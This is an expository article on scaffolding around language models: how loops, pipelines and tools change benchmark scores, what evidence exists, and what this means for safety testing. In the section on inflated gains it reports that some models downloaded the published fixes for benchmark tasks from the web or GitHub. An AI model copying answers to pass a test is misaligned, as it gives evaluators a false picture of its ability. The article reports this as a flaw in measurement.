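# Scaffolding around language models: how it raises performance, and what it means for automated alignment research

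## What scaffolding is and why its value is disputed

Scaffolding is the software and prompting around a language model that put the model to use. Engineers often call it a "harness." A language model takes in text and produces more text. The scaffold determines what text goes in, how many times the model runs, whether a computer executes the output as a command, and which of several outputs reaches the user. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex each consist of a model and a scaffold, so comparing two assistants means comparing both parts at once. The term "scaffolding" is a metaphor in which the model is a building and the code stands around it. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, acknowledges that the term is fuzzy.

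Unlike training, scaffolding doesn't change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold its abilities. Anyone who can send text to a model can therefore build a scaffold for it, perhaps in an afternoon and without the developer's knowledge, whereas training requires access to the weights and usually a lot of money.

A model call is one run of the model, which takes in a text called the prompt and returns a reply. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers charge by the token, so the cost of running a scaffold is usually measured in tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the scaffold puts it into the next prompt. A tool is a program that the scaffold lets the model use, such as a search engine or a terminal for running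 commands. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold runs the tool and puts the result in the next prompt. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair $\langle M, H \rangle$, where $M$ is the model and $H$ is the scaffold. It divides the scaffold into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and other state, and checking the results.

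### One bug, three set-ups

Suppose a small Python program loads a file of numbers and prints their median. A user complains that the answer for one file, sales.txt, is wrong. One part of the program reads the file. The other part is this function:

```
def median(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

The simplest set-up is a single prompt. The user pastes in the function and the complaint, and the model correctly notices that, for a list of even length, the function returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. It rewrites the last line. The fix is sensible, but the answer for sales.txt is still wrong because the fault behind the complaint is in the loader, which the user never pasted. The loader stores the numbers as text, and text sorts alphabetically, so 9, 10 and 11 come out as 10, 11, 9. The fix also makes the program crash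 on lists of even length, because Python can't divide text by two.

With a terminal and a ReAct loop (short for reasoning and acting), the same model writes a line or two of reasoning and then one command at each turn. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The first command runs the program on sales.txt, which prints 11. The second displays the file, which contains three numbers with a median of 10, so a flaw that affects only even-length lists can't be the cause. The third prints the list as the program holds it in memory, with quotation marks around every number. The model changes the loader to convert each entry to a whole number, runs the program again, gets 10 and stops.

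The loop supplied information that the model could not have worked out from the user's message alone. But it stopped at the first success. The even-length flaw is still there, and a file containing 12.5 now crashes the program because the new loader accepts only whole numbers.

A pipeline uses more model calls. One call draws up a plan and a list of cases that a correct program must handle, including even-length lists and decimals. Another call turns the list into tests. The scaffold then starts five separate ReAct loops, each on its own copy of the program, runs the tests on all five results and returns the one that passes the most. Suppose two attempts fail on decimals, two leave the even-length flaw in place and one passes every test. The scaffold returns that last program. Each loop was no more capable than the single loop before, so the gain came from having more attempts and a checker,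 meaning whatever decides if an output is right (here, the tests). The pipeline uses somewhat more than five times as many tokens as the single loop. It also adds a new weak point, because if the planning call had left decimals off the list, the scaffold could have returned a program that fails on them.

### From chained prompts to AutoGPT

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) linked prompts together to make a model's work more transparent to its user and easier to control. AISafety.info cites a paper on a similar system, PromptChainer, as an early use of the word "scaffolding" in connection with language models.

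Chain-of-thought prompting needs only one call to the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. With this prompt, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 with extra training and a separate verifier for its answers.

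Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined written reasoning with action. At step $t$, an agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges that set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where it can influence later actions. PaLM 540B learned the format from one to six examples in the prompt, with its weights frozen.

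ReAct's results were more mixed than its later fame suggests. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct with a simple Wikipedia tool scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for chain of thought without a tool and 28.7% for just asking the question. ReAct did better than either on Fever, a fact-checking test, where it scored 60.9% and chain of thought scored 56.3%. Its clearest success was in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where it completed 71% of games with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% for the best prompt with actions but no thoughts.

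Yao and colleagues also read 200 of the HotpotQA transcripts, and the failures help explain the scores. Invented facts accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 16% of chain of thought's failures but 47% of ReAct's. In one frequent pattern, the ReAct agent kept repeating the same thought and action.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for the successes. In its experiments, performance on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms disrupted the results. This is a serious objection to crediting the written thoughts. It doesn't apply to the other half of the loop, the return of real results to the model, which both arms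 of the original ALFWorld comparison had.

Public excitement about scaffolding began with AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023. It took a goal from the user, had GPT-4 break the goal into sub-tasks, and worked through them with a web browser and a file system, without a person prompting each step. One user gave a version of it the goal of destroying humanity. Some people expected scaffolds to improve so quickly and easily that existing models might reach general intelligence with them. AISafety.info notes that this did not happen. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, observed in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that AutoGPT had caught on before it worked in practice.

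### The dispute of 2023

Christiano nonetheless viewed scaffolds favorably. He argued in his post that building agents from steps a person can follow is a comparatively safe way to reach any given level of ability, and that evaluators should publish more of what they learn about such agents. In the comments he conceded that the more complex agents of the day did only a little better than simple prompting, but he expected them to become important soon.

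Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that scaffolding helped even a little. He distinguished prompt engineering, which clearly helps, from real decomposition, in which a sub-process solves part of a problem and passes its answer to a higher-level process. He knew of no "not-extremely-gerry-mandered task" on which decomposition beat a good prompt, and he asked for examples.

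Another participant offered the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds the agent around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. One part of the scaffold prompts GPT-4 to propose the next task based on the agent's items and completed tasks. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, the game runs it, and any error messages go into the next prompt. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the program is added to a library of skills for later reuse. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents.

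Wang and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time. Putting the tasks in random order cut the number of kinds of item the agent found by 93%, and removing the call that judges success cut it by 73%. These figures overstate what each part is worth in general, since removing a piece from a system designed around it is bound to hurt, and a random order sends the agent after things it cannot make. The same experiments also provide good evidence for the other side, that the model matters. With GPT-4 writing the programs, the agent found 5.7 times as many kinds of item as it did with GPT-3.5 in an otherwise identical scaffold. Using the weaker model therefore reduced the number by about 82%, which is between the reductions from the two removals.

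A comparison of Voyager with simpler scaffolds is closer to Habryka's challenge. In three runs, ReAct never made even a wooden tool. AutoGPT needed 92 rounds on average to make one, and Voyager needed six. These results call for some caution because Wang and colleagues had to adapt both rivals to Minecraft themselves. A second test, in which they gave AutoGPT access to Voyager's skill library, is perhaps more persuasive. On four new tasks, with three tries at each, AutoGPT failed every time without the library and succeeded in four of the twelve tries with it.

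Habryka accepted the example but suggested that scaffolds might look useful only because the people building them couldn't train GPT-4. If OpenAI wanted an agent to play Minecraft, he guessed, it would use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the task itself, and any remaining scaffold would hardly matter. The participant who had brought up Voyager agreed that a trained agent could be better, but argued that training is expensive and extra model calls are cheap by comparison. For many tasks, somebody would therefore get a passable result from an ugly scaffold well before anyone had trained a model to do without one. By then they disagreed mostly about how long scaffolds would keep that lead.

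Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued for scale more directly that year. His post *RSPs are pauses done right* defended responsible scaling policies, which commit a company to pausing or restricting its models if tests show certain dangers. In a comment under it, he wrote that the gains from scaffolding did not generally seem large, especially next to the gains from scaling, and that chain of thought was not much help on most tasks. He cited no measurements. ReAct's result on HotpotQA fits his view but the GSM8K record does not, which suggests that how much scaffolding helps depends heavily on the task.

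Habryka's forecast about training has held up well. Guo and colleagues describe how developers now train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights by letting models practise in interactive environments. The further inference that scaffolds would then stop mattering much has held up less well. In the same survey, Guo and colleagues treat an agent's performance as a property of the model and scaffold together, and still ask whether the bottleneck lies in the model, the scaffold or the fit between them.

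### Why alignment researchers care

Much of this argument took place among people who work on AI safety, for whom it has practical consequences. Before a company releases a model, it may test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it a poor scaffold. In the second case, users who build a better scaffold after release will discover what the test missed. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and AISafety.info argues that safety tests need a good deal of it for this reason.

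Hubinger granted that testers should use the best scaffold they have. He thought the remaining risk was manageable because testers can check directly for the abilities that would make a future scaffold powerful, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors, and because a developer can keep its largest models in-house or share them only with partners whose scaffolds it can inspect. He relied most on the second safeguard, which doesn't help once a model is on general sale, let alone once anyone can download its weights.

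Scaffolding creates a similar difficulty for regulation. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that many policy proposals classify models by how much computation was used to train them. A scaffold can improve a model's performance without changing that amount.

When the parts of a scaffolded system communicate in English or code, people can read what passes between them, which they can't yet do with most of the computation inside a model. This was much of the reason Christiano preferred a weaker model in a more elaborate scaffold to a stronger model alone, if the two systems were equally capable. Habryka thought this advantage would disappear because the quickest way to get capable agents was to train them end to end, and those agents would be hard to audit.

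The other hope is that scaffolds like the pipeline above, which turn additional computation into better answers, could do the same for alignment research. Safety work could then grow with the supply of computing power and depend less on the small number of people trained to do it. Automated alignment researchers, agents that propose alignment methods and run experiments to test them, are an attempt at this. But the median program came with a test suite that made it easy to tell a good repair from a bad one, and there is no such test suite for questions like whether a model is being honest.

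## How far scores move when only the scaffold changes

When Hubinger doubted in 2023 that scaffolding added much, there was little evidence he could have cited. Papers on single techniques reported gains on different benchmarks, and ten points on a set of math problems can't be compared directly with ten points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique, they asked how much more training compute (the computation used to train a model) would have produced the same improvement.

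A model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ on a benchmark without the technique, and a model trained with the same compute scores $p^*$ with it. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$. If a scaffold raises a model's score to that of a similar model trained with five times the compute but no scaffold, the gain is 5.

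The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a whole series of models just to find $C'$. Instead of running their own experiments, Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gave them a lower bound on the gain. Most of the techniques they surveyed came out above 5 and some above 20, so these two headline figures are not the ends of a range. The fine-tuning (extra training) that a technique needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

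Many of those techniques, such as fine-tuning on cleaner data and training a model to use a calculator, were not scaffolds. Only one type of scaffold had enough data for an estimate, and the figure came from an agent called LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which tries several actions at each step, scores them and explores the promising branches further. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-3.5 running in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain was above 10. But LATS considers five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per candidate, so it can use up to $8 \times 5 \times 2 = 80$ times the computation of a single answer. That much extra computation is easier to justify for a few hard questions than for millions of easy ones.

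The unit also has a weakness that matters for agents in particular. On a benchmark where larger models improve only slowly, it converts any other improvement into an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues, for example, put the gain from LATS on HotpotQA at about 400. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points there with plain prompting, so they assumed that every 15 points required ten times the compute. LATS was 39 points ahead of ReAct, which gives $10^{39/15} \approx 400$. They warn that a line through two data points is very uncertain. And if a bare model can't do the task at all, as with Minecraft, no amount of extra training compute is equivalent and the gain has no meaning. Most of the studies from 2026 use a simpler method, in which they hold the model and the tasks fixed, swap the scaffold, and record the changes in score and cost.

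### Large gaps

The biggest differences appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publicly records agents' accuracy and cost on a range of benchmarks. It typically runs each model under two scaffolds per benchmark, one general-purpose and one built for that benchmark. In the post *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to the benchmark-specific one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch equals roughly two years of progress.

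Accuracy also changed a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several gaps from the same leaderboard, measured on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark has 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, and it checks solutions with the projects' own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

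Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds account for more of the differences in their data. They rescaled accuracy so that a point near 100% counts for more than a point in the middle. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variance in this rescaled accuracy. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding a term for each model.

This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The regression holds price constant, and better models tend to cost more, so the price term absorbs some of what a better model contributes. Most comparisons in the data also have the same generalist scaffold on one side, in which the model takes every action, even a web search, by writing Python code. If that scaffold is poor, the choice of scaffold will explain a lot of variance even when the alternatives are ordinary. Gundlach and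 colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and the risk that the specialist scaffolds fit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

Their results on rankings are more troubling for leaderboard readers. On GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that can require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% if the order were random. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly held.

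In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled experiment with preregistered predictions. It tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another split the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out in a fresh context. The largest gap between scaffolds was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

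That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap halves to 14 points. The fault arose when Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. It mostly affected the two scaffolds with separate planning, so counting the failures understates their performance. Leaving them out may overstate it, since the excluded runs may have fetched many web pages because their questions were difficult. The right figure is probably in between. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

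The difference in tools is a bigger problem. Starace's ReAct baseline had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds shared a set of tools, and with Opus they scored nearly the same, both ahead of ReAct. Most of the 28 points therefore comes from the comparison with ReAct, where the tools also differed. The models' built-in reasoning mode was also turned off to save money. A model that can't reason at length before it acts may gain more than usual from a scaffold that makes it plan first.

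Some of the differences between the two planning scaffolds were large, which makes them harder to dismiss. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best score, 86.0%, when it planned first and then executed, compared with 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the study, scored 22.6% when it planned first, clearly below its score with either of the other scaffolds.

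### Small gaps

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, publishes time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes about half the time. It measures most of them with ReAct or with Triframe, a scaffold that proposes several actions at every step and carries out the one rated highest. Readers suspected that commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex would do much better, given how much engineering has gone into them, so METR had a practical reason to check its scaffolds.

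Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. METR gauged the uncertainty with the bootstrap, a standard method that recalculates the results on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. The comparison was slightly generous to METR's scaffolds because it paired Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and earlier measurements suggested that each model did better with that scaffold. Claude Code and Codex were also at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for work with a person present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

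Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from chance, just barely. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, although it took only slightly more turns.

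I would be surprised if the true ratio were that large, and a little arithmetic shows why.

With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and the whole conversation at every turn, which soon adds up to thousands of tokens, so Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the text Goose sends. The ratio is unreliable if one of the totals is incomplete, though Vats and Golev, who list the uneven accounting as a limitation, argue that the ratio still holds because it relies on totals.

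Two larger studies from October 2026 have firmer numbers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. For two of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. For the third, Inkling, the gap was 7.5 points. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. All nine combinations of model and scaffold scored between 84% and 98%, which left little room for models or scaffolds to differ. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another.

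Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons had mostly lacked. This matters because agents are partly random, so identical runs can solve different tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

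Liu and Han bounded the differences in pass rate on a separate set of 445 scorable tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, the difference was within 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. These two scaffolds are at opposite extremes in how much text they send with every step. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

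One exception is Qwen3.8-27B, with which OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The transcripts suggest this was because Claude Code asked the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended when a reply hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. Another exception is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, where OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

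Scaffolds with equal scores could still be good at different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the probability at 84% that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Liu and Han looked for the same pattern in tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run. In the second run, five of these tasks were solved by the same scaffold as before and seven by the other, about what chance would give. Twelve tasks are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to read much into a list of tasks that only one scaffold solved, unless the test has been repeated.

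Costs also varied in Liu and Han's study, but by much less than fortyfold. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable improvement. Shorter instructions didn't always lower the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent was the lightest scaffold but used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and the conversation grows with each step.

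### Why both results can be true

How far scores move depends largely on how bad the worse scaffold is. The scaffolds in the null results are all competent, even the simple ones. ReAct and mini-SWE-agent do very little, but they give the model a working terminal and show it the results of its actions. The leaderboard's generalist scaffold may have actively hindered the model. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case where one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gap that mostly reflects whether the agent was connected properly.

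An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how the choice of what to compare can fix the answer in advance. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no way to retry a failed action, compress a long context or check its work. The improved one added retries and compression, and the full one added checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. The average scores, in percent, were:

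| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moves the score by 8.5 to 13 points (across a row), while changing the model moves it by 2.5 to 5 (down a column). Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and they argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability the scaffold is often the stronger influence. But they chose these models for being nearly tied on a public leaderboard, and they designed the scaffolds to differ. The ratio could easily have been below one if they had included a weaker model or used three finished products as the scaffolds. The gain of at least 8.5 points from the minimal to the full scaffold is more useful than the ratio, though the minimal scaffold was deliberately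 bare.

The kind of task also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. A model fixing a bug needs to read files, edit them and run tests, and a plain terminal allows all of that. Questions like those in GAIA depend more on how well the agent can search and read the web, so changing the tools can make a real difference. Task type can't be the whole explanation, because the leaderboard's gaps of 34 points and more were on programming tasks. Scaffolds may also matter less for stronger models. Guo and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored anywhere from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with one scaffold and 77.6% with another. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 run against this pattern.

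Some of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. The hundredfold figure from Gundlach and colleagues is a cost saving at equal accuracy, whereas METR compared only how much the agents could do. The scaffold matters to a company paying for millions of agent runs even if every option solves the same number of tasks. It matters less for finding out what a model can do, provided the scaffold is decent and doesn't clash with that model.

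### What inflates a measured gain

A new scaffold can look better than an old one because it uses more computation. LATS used 80 times the computation of the prompt it beat. A fair comparison gives both scaffolds the same amount of computation, or plots each one's score against the computation it used. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents scored only 1.5 points more than a single agent when both made the same number of model calls, a difference well within the noise. The team only tied with the single agent even when it used two to three times the computation.

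Token budgets are hard to match across scaffolds. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches the number of tokens each system was allowed to request, because counts of the tokens used were unreliable. Even with equal totals, systems with more agents have fewer tokens left for reasoning, because each agent brings its own instructions and message history (*PACE*, 2026). METR checked whether the budget was too small for the more elaborate scaffold by giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

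A weak baseline does the same damage less visibly, because the reader sees only that the new scaffold scored higher. Researchers tend to spend far more time on their own system than on the baseline. They can correct for this by comparing against more than one baseline, including the best simple scaffold available, and by putting similar effort into getting each one to work. A gain over mini-SWE-agent means more than a gain over a loop without retries, since mini-SWE-agent has been competitive with commercial products.

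A developer can also raise a score by tuning the scaffold to the benchmark. Adjusting prompts and tools until the score rises will produce some changes that help in general and some that help only on those tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that customising a scaffold for each model risks this kind of tuning, known as hill-climbing. In the worst case, the scaffold leaks answers directly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, came with worked examples that overlapped the test questions. The standard protection is a held-out test, a set of tasks that nobody tuning the scaffold has seen. Trying the finished scaffold on a different benchmark is a stronger protection, because tasks from the same source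 tend to share quirks.

Comparing scaffolds with different tools is especially misleading when only one has internet access. The bug reports in SWE-bench come from public projects, so the correct fix is usually online. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the fix in 71% of their attempts, and they discarded those runs. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those successes remained. The 114 lost successes are nearly 16% of the benchmark's original 731 tasks, a larger difference than most of the scaffold effects in the controlled studies. A scaffold with a web tool would have beaten one without it by a wide margin simply because the model could copy answers. Both studies now block all network access except to the model itself. To test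 the tools themselves, researchers can keep the loop the same and change only the tools, which would have settled the question that Starace's baseline left open.

Technical faults can push a result either way, and they look just like failures of the model. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Anthropic describes how a strict memory limit can shut down an agent's computer over a momentary spike, ending a run that would otherwise have succeeded. To correct for such faults, METR found the tasks where one scaffold did far worse than the other, read those transcripts, and rescored the runs where the fault was technical. Researchers who do this should read both scaffolds' transcripts equally closely, or they will correct only the scores of the scaffold they hope will win. Starace reports results with and without the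 faulty runs, so readers can see how much excluding them changes the result. Whether something counts as a fault can also be a matter of judgement. OpenCode's failure to continue a cut-off reply looks like a bug, but it is also how the product behaves for its users.

The last source of inflation is chance on small task sets, which is the easiest to calculate and perhaps the most often ignored. On 45 tasks, two runs typically differ on about six. If all six favoured the same scaffold, it would lead by 13 points, and the probability of a split that lopsided by chance would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%, just under the usual 5% threshold. A five-to-one split would be far from significant. Liu and Han estimate that a true difference of 13 points would be detected only about half the time on a set that small. With 445 tasks, researchers would detect a difference of about 5 points four times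 in five.

Many published comparisons are even smaller. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's score on 15 τ-bench tasks by 27 points, or four tasks, which was not statistically significant. Rerunning one unchanged combination moved its score from 73% to 87%. A single run can mislead even on a large set of tasks. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have been statistically significant if that had been the only run. Repeating an unchanged run is the easiest remedy, and it matters most when researchers have tried many scaffolds and report only the best, because the best score is usually partly due to luck.

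### Reporting the scaffold with the score

None of these checks is possible if a score comes with only the name of a model. Zhang and colleagues want every published result to include a Harness Card, which describes the scaffold, including its tools, context management, retry rules, checks and budgets. For claims about which model is better, they would accept tests that use the same scaffold for every model or a grid that varies both. The smallest useful grid has two models and two scaffolds, with everything else the same, and is enough to show whether the better model changes with the scaffold.

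Zhang and colleagues accept using the same scaffold for every model as a valid way to compare them, but any standard scaffold will suit some models better than others. OpenCode's 9-point deficit with one model and 14-point lead with another show how much the choice of scaffold could distort the comparison. Customers buy the model and scaffold together and can reasonably judge them together, but a researcher has to separate them to know whether a new model is better than the last one or somebody has only improved the software around it. Even a careful evaluator's own scaffold changes over time. Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Without that note, a reader might credit a jump in scores that month to the models.

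The case for disclosure doesn't depend on Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. Liu and Han found evidence against that claim for finished coding products, but they also recommend naming the model beside every scaffold comparison and reporting a rerun with nothing changed, because nobody can tell in advance which models and scaffolds will work badly together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has limits. A developer can describe a scaffold in full and still have chosen it because it makes one model look better.

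Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing a model in the scaffold people will actually use if the goal is to predict ordinary use, and running several scaffolds and taking the best result if the goal is elicitation, as in safety testing. But testers can try only scaffolds that already exist, so Davidson and colleagues recommend treating a measured ability as a lower bound and introducing protections before a model reaches a dangerous level. How much margin to leave is still a guess. The evidence suggests that another general-purpose scaffold would usually add only a few points on routine programming tasks where the model already has a competent one, but the tasks that worry safety testers are often ones for which nobody has built a competent scaffold yet.

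## Taking many attempts and choosing one

Identical runs of an agent can end differently, as Liu and Han's reruns showed. This randomness makes scaffolds hard to compare, but a scaffold can also use it by running the model several times on the same task and keeping one result. The pipeline that repaired the median program did this with five loops. The benefit of this approach depends on how often at least one attempt is right and how reliably the scaffold can pick it.

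### How often at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore

$$C_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The first ten attempts bring the chance to 65%, and the next ten add only 23 points.

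*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five benchmarks with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt. With 250 attempts per task, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56% of tasks, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. In the same scaffold, five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more tasks for less money than one attempt by GPT-4o (29.6% for $10.80, compared with 24% for $39).

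Some of the largest gains probably come in large part from guessing. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of problems on MATH, a benchmark of fairly hard math problems, with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000 attempts. Only the final answer is graded, and many answers are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but those solutions came from a much stronger model on easier problems.

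The formula applies to one task at a time, and it goes wrong if $p$ is a benchmark's average success rate. If a model has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is 10%, but twenty attempts at each task cover only 49% of the tasks because the model can't do the other half. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula with an average $p$ gives an upper bound on coverage, which is reached only if every task is equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the 2024 data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. The formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but the actual figure was 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

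Hard tasks also determine how coverage grows once the easy ones are solved. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with $k$, but the average of that chance over a benchmark often shrinks only as a power of $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this slower decline to the tasks with very low success rates. If the average falls as $k^{-1/2}$, for example, halving it takes four times as many attempts.

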